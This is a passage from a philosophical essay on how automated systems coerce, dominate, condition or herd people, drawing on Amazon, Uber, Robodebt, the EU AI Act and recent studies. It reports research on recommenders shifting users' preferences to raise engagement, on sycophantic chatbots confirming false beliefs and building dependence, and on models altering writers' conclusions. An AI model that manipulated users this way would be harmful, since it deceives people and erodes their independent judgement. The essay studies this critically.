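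A threat to a courier's score needn't coerce her. If she delivers for pocket money and two rival apps would take her tomorrow, she can reasonably say no. If she earns most of her rent through the app and a low score means a week without work, she probably can't. The same message sent to every courier in the city may therefore coerce only some of them, and the company can't tell which ones from the wording.

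Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. In David Zimmerman's example, an employer prevents anyone from building a boat to leave an island, then offers starvation wages to a destitute person there. An app would be doing something similar if it barred its couriers from working for rivals and then offered them poor shifts. It seems clearer to say that the app coerces its couriers through the ban, then exploits their lack of alternatives by offering them bad shifts.

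Kiener reports that almost all theorists think only a person or a group of people can coerce, as opposed to mere circumstances. When managers write the rule about scores, the company meets this condition, because the app delivers its threat much as a letter would. The case is harder if managers only told a learning system to fill shifts, and the system learned by trial and error that couriers accept more of them after a message about their scores, because nobody decided to threaten anyone. Several firms may also have built parts of the system. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, draw on a three-day workshop with thirty experts and conclude that this division of work makes it hard to identify who controlled a decision and who should answer for it.

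Joel Feinberg describes a coercer as having gained control of the victim's "option-switches", so that she can't both refuse the demand and escape the penalty. This suggests that the delivery company controls the switches, whoever wrote the software, because only the company decides who gets shifts. If its managers see the messages and let them continue, they have adopted the threat. If they never look, they are more accurately called negligent than coercive, though the courier is in the same position either way.

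Suppose instead that the app gives no information about scores, but couriers suspect that refusing shifts counts against them, and one of them accepts every shift to be safe. Nobody has told her that she will be penalized for refusing, so she is not coerced on Nozick's account. Yet she has less control over her Fridays than a courier who knows the exact penalty for refusing.

### Subordination without a threat

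In Philip Pettit's theory, someone dominates another person if he has the power to interfere in her choices and she has no control over how he uses it, even if he never does. The slave of a kindly master who never gives orders is still dominated, because she depends on his remaining kind. Pettit's test, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), is whether people can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A courier who accepts every shift in case the app is counting her refusals does not pass this test.

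Critics object that this makes domination far too common, because it would include a muscular neighbour who could overpower most people on his street and a stranger who could take the last seat in a café. Defenders usually reply that laws and social sanctions already check the neighbour, and that losing a seat isn't serious enough to matter. A reasonable version of the theory would therefore cover only unchecked power over important things, in relationships that people can't easily leave. That still includes many jobs and nearly all dealings with the state.

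Other philosophers think the underlying wrong is inferior rank. MacRae notes in *Does domination require unequal power?* that many of them see domination as fundamentally a kind of unjust inequality of power. Dorothea Gädeke tests the idea on a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slave owner. During the robbery he has all the power, but it would be strange to say that he dominates his victim, because society recognises the slave owner as a person with rights and treats the robber as property. On this relational view, people are subordinate when laws and customs give their voices less weight than other people's.

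A system that is benevolent, accurate and impossible to question is a difficult test for both theories. Imagine a city that allocates social housing with a program that always puts the neediest family first. An applicant who is fortieth on the list cannot find out why, and nobody in the housing office has the authority to review her ranking.

Pettit thinks that only agents can dominate, so he would attribute any domination here to the city council, not the program. The council could change the program's priorities at any time, so applicants depend on its continuing to want a fair list. Its power over them is unchecked even if the results are good. Frank Lovett, another defender of this tradition, argued that public and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the people under them had no part in making them. *Digital Domination* (2025) discusses a similar argument by Sparks and Jayaram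 that government by algorithm may protect people from domination better than human rule does, though they accept that algorithms could also make it worse. The argument has some force, because a program that applies published rules doesn't favour particular applicants, as a housing officer with wide discretion might. But it doesn't help the families on this list, who can't see the rules, however consistently the program applies them.

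On the relational view, it matters who has to use the list. If the mayor's daughter waits on it like everybody else, the system doesn't rank one applicant's voice below another's, though it still places all of them below the officials who run it. If wealthier residents get a human adviser and only poor families get an answer that nobody will explain, the city is treating the poor as people it doesn't have to listen to. That is an additional wrong, which Pettit's theory tends to leave out because it focuses on what the council could do.

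So the housing program subordinates people, although a cruel or careless one would harm them more. The example also assumes that the city's list is accurate, which no real applicant could know. If nobody outside the council can question the list, families have to trust that it is right.

### Algorithms as bosses

Amazon's warehouses are the best-known case. Lecher (2019), in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate*, revealed a September 2018 letter from a lawyer for the company to the US National Labor Relations Board. According to the letter, the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". It also recorded "time off task", the gaps when a worker wasn't scanning packages. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that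 in about a year the company dismissed about 300 full-time workers, roughly a tenth of the workforce, at its Baltimore site for inefficiency.

Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company said that an outside lawyer had got the facts wrong and that it was correcting the record with the board. Even the letter described some human involvement. Each day managers asked workers about absences, such as trips to the toilet, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them.

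The disagreement matters legally, but resolving it would only partly settle whether the worker is subordinated. If a manager can cancel a warning at his discretion, the worker has one more person to keep on good terms with. Her position improves only if she can require him to consider her explanation and can challenge his answer. As for coercion, an employer may usually insist on a reasonable pace of work, so a warning for persistent slowness needn't threaten anything the worker is entitled to. A warning for missing a target she can meet only by not going to the toilet does, because she is entitled to toilet breaks.

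The scale of such systems makes individual challenges harder. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) reports that Amazon issued more than 13,000 "disciplines", a term that covers warnings, suspensions and firings, in a year at a site with about 5,300 employees. The company told a judge that handing over the notices would be "unduly burdensome". *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), based on two years of ethnographic research on Amazon's fulfilment centres, found that workers resist the tracking partly by tricking it, which gives them some relief but no say in the target. The tracking remains in dispute. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026), a campaigning article, draws on internal documents that a Canadian labour board obtained.

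Algorithms can also change what people earn without threatening them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) examined 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom, before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. Afterwards drivers earned less and spent more time waiting for jobs, their pay became harder to predict, and the gap between the best and worst paid widened. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. The drivers shared their own data, so they may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for work.

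None of this fits Nozick's account of coercion, because Uber didn't demand anything new. It fits Pettit's account of domination well, since Uber could rewrite the terms of every trip and drivers could only accept them or stop driving. The paper also cites research on Wolt, a food delivery app, whose workers found its algorithmic management less harsh than Uber's. By Pettit's standard, Wolt may still dominate its workers, because milder management doesn't necessarily give them more control over the app.

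### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme both coerced and subordinated people on a very large scale, using only simple arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' records with their tax returns to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but tax records showed only income over longer periods, so the system averaged that income across the fortnights.

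For example, a woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would average her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. She would then appear to have had earnings in the fortnights when she had reported none, and the system would calculate a debt. She would have to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government passed unpaid debts to private collectors and took money from people's tax refunds.

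In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement and found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

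Robodebt meets both parts of Wertheimer's test. The state threatened to take money that people were entitled to keep, and someone who had thrown away her old payslips often had no reasonable choice but to pay. Robodebt also subordinated people, even though they had a formal right to appeal. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department neither challenged those decisions in court nor stopped averaging, so each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. A right of appeal is therefore a weak check on an automated system unless a successful appeal can also change the system.

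### What "unjustifiably" allows

States and employers can't do without some pressure. A tax office fines people who don't file returns, and a hospital disciplines a nurse who keeps missing shifts. The High-Level Expert Group therefore objects only to AI systems that *unjustifiably* coerce or subordinate people. If coercion means threatening to leave people worse off than they are entitled to be, deciding whether a threat is coercive already settles much of whether it is justified. William Edmundson has argued that, on this definition, a state that enforces just laws isn't coercing anyone. Philosophers who define coercion without moral terms find this implausible, since a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is surely coercing someone, and rightly. Both sides still need to work out when an organisation may put this kind of pressure on people.

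The rules have to be public, so that people know what the system requires of them and what will happen if they refuse. This would help the courier who is guessing about her score. Publishing the rules isn't enough, because a government can publish unjust rules and apply them strictly. Lovett once accepted that racial segregation under strict, explicit rules might cease to be domination, though it would still be oppression. That conclusion is hard to accept when one group writes the rules and another has to live under them. People subject to a system also need some influence over its rules, whether through elections, a union or the courts.

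The pressure must also be in proportion to a legitimate purpose. France's highest administrative court had to apply this idea to Amazon's French warehouses. In December 2023 the national data protection authority fined the company €32 million, a decision summarised in the EDPB's *Employee monitoring* (2024). According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court reversed part of that decision two years later and ruled that three of the measurements were lawful:

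- One flagged items that a worker stored less than 1.25 seconds apart, which can be a sign of mistakes.
- Another recorded a scanner's inactivity only after ten minutes.
- The third covered the periods just before and after scheduled breaks.

But Amazon couldn't show why it needed to keep every measurement for 31 days, and the court set the fine at €15 million. The regulator and the court disagreed about the same scanners, so deciding what is proportionate leaves room for judgement. Still, a company has to give a reason for each measurement, and the chance that it might need the data wasn't enough.

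People must be able to appeal to someone who can correct the decision and, as Robodebt shows, the rule behind it. In serious cases the penalty should not take effect until the appeal is decided, because someone who gets their job back after two months has still gone without the wages they needed for rent.

Consent can justify pressure that would otherwise be wrong. In Craig Carr's example, a coach threatens to take a player out of the game unless he sticks to the plan. The player joined the team on those terms and can leave it. A courier who can choose from several good employers is in a similar position, but one who would lose her home without work from a particular app is not. The labour movement has long argued that being able to choose a boss doesn't free people from having one if everyone without property must work for somebody. That seems right as a criticism of relying on consent alone,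 but a worker who can easily leave still has a real check on any particular boss. Consent can justify almost none of the pressure a welfare agency applies, because claimants can't take their case to another agency. A state therefore has to meet the other conditions more strictly than a company whose workers have real alternatives.

For the courier, a justified version of the system would publish how refusals affect her score, keep the effect small and temporary, and let her get it reversed if she was ill. It would still pressure her to work on Friday, but no more than an ordinary rota does.

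### The ban on social scoring

EU law forbids one kind of automated pressure. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that rate people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment. One is treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, as when a city refuses a child a nursery place because her father has unpaid parking fines. The other is treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The Commission's original 2021 proposal applied only to public authorities, but the final law also covers companies.

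The ban on using scores in unrelated settings addresses a real danger. A score that affects only a courier's Friday shifts gives a company limited power over her. If the same score also affected her rent, her insurance and her daughter's schooling, she could hardly risk refusing the company anything, even if each penalty were mild.

Her actual score would probably be legal. It uses her conduct at work to allocate work, so she would have to show that the penalty was unjustified or disproportionate. Suspending her for a month over one refusal might qualify, but making her choose her shifts slightly later almost certainly wouldn't. The ban probably wouldn't cover Robodebt either. Robodebt checked people's income, not their social behaviour, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people.

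Article 5(1)(c) does not give anyone a right to question a score. A rating can be lawful under the article if it is used only in the context its data came from and its effects are proportionate, even if nobody will explain or reconsider it. The ban therefore protects people more from coercion than from subordination. Workers and claimants who want a person to review their score have to rely on other laws, mainly data protection and employment law.

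## When does an AI system condition or herd people?

The delivery app got its courier to work on Friday by threatening to penalise her if she refused, but she still wanted the evening off. If the app conditioned her instead, by giving her a small bonus and some praise for every extra shift, she might come to want the shifts after a few months, without any threat. Herding makes people's separate judgement count for less, and it can do this without changing what they want.

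In psychology, reinforcement occurs when a consequence makes the behaviour before it more frequent. In the mid-twentieth century, B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck a disc for grain. Pigeons that got grain for every peck soon gave up when the grain stopped. Pigeons that got it after an unpredictable number of pecks kept going much longer, because they were used to long runs without grain. Slot machines pay out on this kind of variable schedule. Social media apps are similar in that most visits turn up little of interest, but an occasional one turns up a message from an old friend. Unlike a slot machine, which has the same schedule for every player, a learning system can identify which rewards bring a particular person back, and when.

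### A feed that changes its viewer

A recommender is a program that picks which videos, posts or products each person sees. Companies often train recommenders to raise engagement, which they measure in clicks or minutes of viewing. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain why this can create an incentive to change people. People's preferences affect what they watch but are also affected by it. A recommender can therefore raise engagement by finding videos people like, or by changing their preferences so that they are easier to keep watching.

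Suppose an app shows a user one video each evening, and she watches five minutes of any cooking video. She watches only four minutes of the first video of people quarrelling about politics, but each one makes her watch the next for half a minute longer, up to ten minutes. A recommender that maximises each evening's viewing shows her cooking every night and gets 150 minutes of viewing over thirty evenings. One that maximises the month's total shows her quarrels. This gets a minute less than cooking would on the first evening and half a minute less on the second, but the total catches up by the fifth evening and reaches 261 minutes by the thirtieth. Nobody at the company has to intend this. Training favours whichever sequence of videos produces the most viewing, whether it serves her existing tastes or replaces them.

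In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree, so training a system only for the next click doesn't remove the problem. The simulated users changed their preferences by a rule that the researchers took from earlier work. The simulations therefore support the claim that recommenders have an incentive to shift users' preferences, but they don't show how far real feeds have done so.

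The best evidence from a real feed concerns political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithmic feed came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The people who were moved also shifted towards Republican policy priorities, but their party loyalties and their hostility to the other side didn't change.

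Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but this option may do little for people who already follow accounts the algorithm led them to. The experiment's effects were modest, and it can't separate conditioning from ordinary persuasion by the posts.

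Companies do have some choice here. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining engagement rewards with personalization increased extremism and polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts in a large field experiment and reduced polarization without sacrificing engagement.

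### Wanting more and liking less

Conversations with a chatbot can build a habit in the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one with cold, formal replies to one with warm replies that encouraged a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

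In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Over the same weeks, people grew sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the warm versions. They also felt less understood than at the start. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. Some people, for example, gamble compulsively without much enjoying it. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

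Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, just before participants lost daily access, so some of it may be ordinary regret at an ending. But the trial had randomly assigned comparison groups, which much of the earlier evidence lacked. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that an earlier study linking longer chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence had no control group. Technical researchers have also paid the subject little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to thinking skills or mental health.

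### When the person is glad of the change

A man who keeps returning to a chatbot he no longer enjoys may well wish he didn't want to. On Frankfurt's account he resembles the unwilling addict, and it is easy to say that he has lost some autonomy. The woman with the political videos is a harder case because the app produced both her desire to watch and her gladness at having that desire. After a month she may say that she used to be shallow and has finally woken up to what matters.

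According to historical theories of autonomy, it matters how she came by them. Christman asks, roughly, whether a person would have resisted the process had she paid attention to it at the time. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) makes a related distinction using the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, whereas someone who deliberately trains herself to enjoy what is within her reach controls the change. The woman never set out to enjoy quarrels, and she might well object if she learned that the app had chosen them because they added 111 minutes a month.

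Every upbringing conditions people, so a theory that objects to conditioning as such fails. Parents praise a toddler for sharing her toys long before she can weigh the reasons for sharing. If preferences produced by rewards people didn't choose could not count as their own, hardly anyone would have preferences of their own.

Parents condition children too, but their influence can differ from that of an AI system. Decent parents try to raise a child who can later question what they taught her, which Joel Feinberg described as respecting her right to an open future. Teachers and friends also reward her for other things, so no single influence controls the whole process. A recommender trained on engagement isn't trained towards any comparable aim, and it adjusts to her reactions far more often than a parent could. Some upbringings also fail by this standard, such as that of a sect that punishes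 every doubt, and people object to them for much the same reason.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a test that engineers can compute. They estimate how a person's preferences would have drifted if a recommender had shown her items at random, and treat a large departure from that "natural" drift as a warning. In simulations, they also trained a recommender with a penalty for such departures, and it avoided manipulative behaviour while still generating engagement. But a random feed isn't necessarily neutral, because items drawn at random from a library full of quarrels would still be mostly quarrels. A small departure therefore doesn't prove a recommender harmless, although a large one is a good reason to inspect it more closely.

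### From nudge to hypernudge

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) argued for steering people gently. A nudge changes behaviour predictably without removing any options or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a canteen might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol new staff in a pension scheme that they can leave by ticking a box.

Sunstein defends nudging partly by arguing that nobody can avoid it. The canteen has to put something at eye level, and whoever designs a form has to decide how to treat a blank answer. He adds that people can easily decline a nudge, that a good one makes them better off by their own standards, and that sensible defaults free their attention for decisions they care about more. The first point is limited, because although the canteen has to arrange the food somehow, arranging it to change what people eat is a decision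 that somebody has to justify. The other points are stronger. An employee who always meant to start saving but never filled in the form governs her life at least as well if she is enrolled by default.

Karen Yeung argued in 2017 that data-driven systems had produced a more powerful form of nudge, which she called the hypernudge. It uses data about a person to keep rearranging her options as she responds. A canteen shelf arranged as a nudge looks the same to everyone, but a food delivery app could detect that one customer gives in to dessert offers after ten at night when he has slept badly, and send him an offer then.

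He can still say no, so the app technically meets Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge. But the safeguards in Sunstein's defence are weaker here. Other people can't criticise an arrangement that only this customer sees. He can easily decline one offer, but the app can learn from the refusal and try a different one tomorrow. The app also selects offers based on what he buys, which may be the opposite of what he would choose for himself. Yeung doubted that asking people to accept a privacy notice could solve this, and it is hard to see how the customer could have agreed in advance to the app exploiting a weakness nobody had yet discovered. Personalisation isn't wrong in itself. A reminder that learns when he tends to forget his medication would pass Sunstein's test more easily than the fruit does.

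### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Some people now hand decisions to a chatbot without being steered into it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person disempowered in a situation when her beliefs about it are inaccurate, when her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or when her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, talk her into priorities that aren't her own, or draft a public comment that doesn't reflect her views.

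Conversations rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Claude models rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe in every conversation that passed an initial screening. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those on software.

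The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then told Claude that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no sign of distorted value judgements, but people whose values have shifted have no reason to complain about it. These figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out. They are also rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the ratings came within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

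In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. In the most common pattern of belief distortion, a user asked for confirmation, got it, and built further on it. A false belief feels like any other belief to the person who holds it, and conversations in which users had adopted one still scored above average. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. These ratings matter because companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, so a chatbot can learn to give users the confirmation they seek.

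*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports part of this explanation. In it, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got a flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got an unflattering one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality.

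Flattery doesn't necessarily drive people to extremes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants choices drawn from thirty tasks, such as dividing savings between investments or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those with no chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push them apart. A chatbot can therefore side with each of its users and still make them more alike. A version made to flatter more was less popular, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues found. People may want support in a quarrel but information about an investment,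 so both results could be right.

### How sensible people go wrong together

Convergence is good when people have learned the same fact, but it can also happen when they have merely watched each other. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens and called it an information cascade.

Suppose the residents of a town choose one after another between two new clinics, one of which is better. Each resident has a private hint, perhaps a friend's experience, that points to the better clinic 70% of the time, and can see what earlier residents chose but not why. Ana goes first and follows her hint. Ben can infer Ana's hint from her choice. If his hint agrees with hers, he chooses the same clinic, and if it doesn't, the two hints cancel out and he follows his own.

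If Ana and Ben have chosen the same clinic, Carla knows that two hints favour it. She joins them even if her own hint points the other way, because it is outnumbered two to one. Dan therefore can't infer her hint from her choice, so he is in the same position she was and chooses the same clinic. So does everyone after him, no matter how many of their hints point the other way.

Ana and Ben are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they split, their hints cancel out, and the next two residents start afresh. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is a wrong one is therefore

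0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.155, or 15.5%.

By the tenth resident, a cascade has begun in nearly 99% of cases. But it is easy to overturn because it is based on only two hints, and one published comparison of the clinics' results could outweigh them.

People do herd to some extent. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. When listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song, the hits were bigger, and different songs became hits in separate groups of listeners. A recommender that puts the most popular items at the top reproduces these conditions for all its users.

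A shared adviser can have the same effect without anyone watching anyone else. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent judges can be far more reliable than any one of them. If 101 people each judge correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong less than once in 50,000 decisions. If they all instead follow an AI adviser that is right 90% of the time, each judges better than before, but the majority is wrong one time in ten, about as often as a majority of only nine of them judging independently.

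This can happen even if only some of them defer. If 30 of the 101 follow the adviser and the other 71 judge for themselves, the majority is still wrong nearly 6% of the time, because 30 votes on the wrong side are hard to outweigh. The 71 may also get worse at judging if they gradually lose the habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this danger for people who oversee AI. Real people were never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers, so the true loss is smaller than these figures suggest. How much smaller depends on how far people follow AI and how similar its answers are.

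### Are people becoming more alike?

People follow AI quite often, though not blindly. In an experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's opposing view in 21.0% of cases and didn't change their view at all in 22.1%. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people adopted moral advice much less often when the AI justified it badly.

Consulting several chatbots may not give someone several independent opinions. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions by models from five companies. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and dropping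 the anxiety. Two of the nine human writers made the same recommendation, while others wrote about religious purification or the futility of trying to control life.

When the researchers asked for variety, each model produced only about half of the human arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. The gap between the models and ordinary citizens is probably smaller, because newspaper editors have good reason to invite contributors who disagree.

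Similar answers from models would matter less if people rewrote them. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily wrote essays that resembled each other, and the share of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without a chatbot. Those who used it lightly wrote much like people who had none. But participants chose how much to use it, so people with no firm opinion may have relied on it more.

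A second test avoids that problem. The researchers gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars and asked for revisions. The students' own revisions had been small and had gone in many directions. The models' changes were larger and all went in much the same direction, towards approval of the cars. The models sometimes altered a writer's conclusion when asked only to correct the grammar.

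Other researchers think the alarm goes beyond the evidence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a prominent claim that models give nearly interchangeable answers to open questions. They found that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same question, though some remained after they accounted for this. They also found that different prompts made answers more varied. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so their answers converged partly because they learned.

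There is fairly good evidence that models argue more alike than people do, and that heavy use of them carries some of this similarity into people's writing. The evidence that whole populations now think more alike is much weaker. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) simulates models and people learning from each other until everyone holds the same extreme belief, but it doesn't test this on real people.

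### What a public can lose

Nobody in the town with the two clinics acted unreasonably. Carla cut her own chance of error from 30% to 15.5% by joining the cascade. But she also stopped passing on what she knew, which harmed the people who came after her. She could consent only to the effect on herself, so herding can wrong a public even if each member chose freely.

Democracies depend on people passing on what they know. Suppose a council consults residents about a new road, and 500 of them ask the same AI assistant to improve their letters. One farmer's draft mentions that the lower field floods every March. If the assistant replaces that detail with a general point about environmental impact, she may be pleased with the letter, but the council will build on the field without knowing that it floods. If the assistant makes the other letters general in the same way, the council will receive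 500 letters that contain perhaps four different arguments.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau worried about something similar in *The Social Contract* (1762). He wanted informed citizens to form their own opinions before voting. If they vote in blocs, he wrote, there are only as many votes as there are blocs, and if one bloc outweighs all the rest, the result is merely that bloc's private opinion. He even imagined citizens who don't communicate at all, which would deprive them of everything they learn by arguing. Many countries have a more modest version of his idea and forbid the publication of exit polls until voting has ended.

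Parties, churches and newspapers have long told people what to think, but they were rivals with known loyalties, and someone who distrusted one could find another that disagreed with it. Someone who distrusts a chatbot has less choice if the others make the same arguments. Most people also know which side a party newspaper is on, but they may mistake a chatbot's hedged answer for a neutral one.

A very accurate adviser would remove much of the worry about errors, but voters also set priorities, such as how much quiet a town should give up for jobs, and nobody can score those answers as 90% correct. If most residents take their priorities from one assistant, the company that trains it has a power over them that Pettit would call domination, even if it never uses that power. The company could change the town's priorities with an update, and few residents would have opinions of their own to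 compare with the new priorities.

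## Why should a person decide if a machine decides better?

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims to decide. A program gets 5% of them wrong and trained officials get 8% wrong, which is 500 mistakes for the program and 800 for the officials. Requiring officials to decide therefore results in 300 more wrong decisions. Some of these are payments to people who don't qualify. Others deny families money they are entitled to, and whoever required officials to decide owes those families a reason for that choice.

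*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. This looks like a clear mistake, because nobody's dignity depends on whether a person or a program looks for bad pipes. The choice is harder for benefit claims, because those decisions are about people.

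*The right to human decision* distinguishes three possible demands: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a ban on machines for certain kinds of decision. Only the ban is sure to result in all 300 extra mistakes. So for each argument for human decisions, it matters whether a person has to decide the claim or only has to be available to review it afterwards.

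### The case for the machine

Human decision-makers are often inconsistent. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges, mostly in American criminal courts. Asylum judges' decisions differ enormously from one judge to another, even when courts assign cases at random. Judges say they weigh many factors when setting bail, but in one experiment a rule with only two factors best described how three-quarters of the participants decided.

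The review cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' decisions to release defendants with an algorithm's. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct, mainly failure to appear in court, almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, the algorithm could have cut such misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing misconduct. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it applied their approach more consistently.

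Other comparisons favour people. A 2025 study by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, also in the review, found that a widely used risk score misclassified more defendants than judges did and was needlessly harsh about cash bail. An office therefore has to show that its own program is better, and can't assume so because some other programs are.

Huq thinks people have no general right to a human decision where a program decides better. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that doesn't rely on flawed data, meets common standards of performance, and has due process, privacy and equality built in. A claimant could then complain that the office had used a bad program, but couldn't object to the use of a program in itself. Huq limits this to decisions that governments make in large numbers, with enough past data to predict from. He excludes moral judgements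 and cases where there is nothing suitable to measure.

Some people would also rather deal with a machine. A woman who has to explain a gap in her job search by describing a miscarriage may prefer to type it into a form. Huq argues that appearing before an official can itself be humiliating, especially for welfare claimants, and notes that users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Even Shany, a leading defender of the right to a human decision, accepts in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that some people may prefer AI decisions. A ban on AI decisions would override this woman's wishes in the name of her dignity, much as the French court overrode Manuel Wackenheim's when it upheld the ban on his work. Respect for autonomy therefore supports giving people a choice.

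### Being treated as an object

The EGE objected that machine decisions treat people like objects or data. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, develops this objection, arguing that algorithms reduce people from moral agents with feelings and aspirations to a technical set of data. But an official who spends four minutes on each file also sees little more than data. Having a human decide does not guarantee respect either. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order hijacked planes shot down, because the law treated the people on board as objects.

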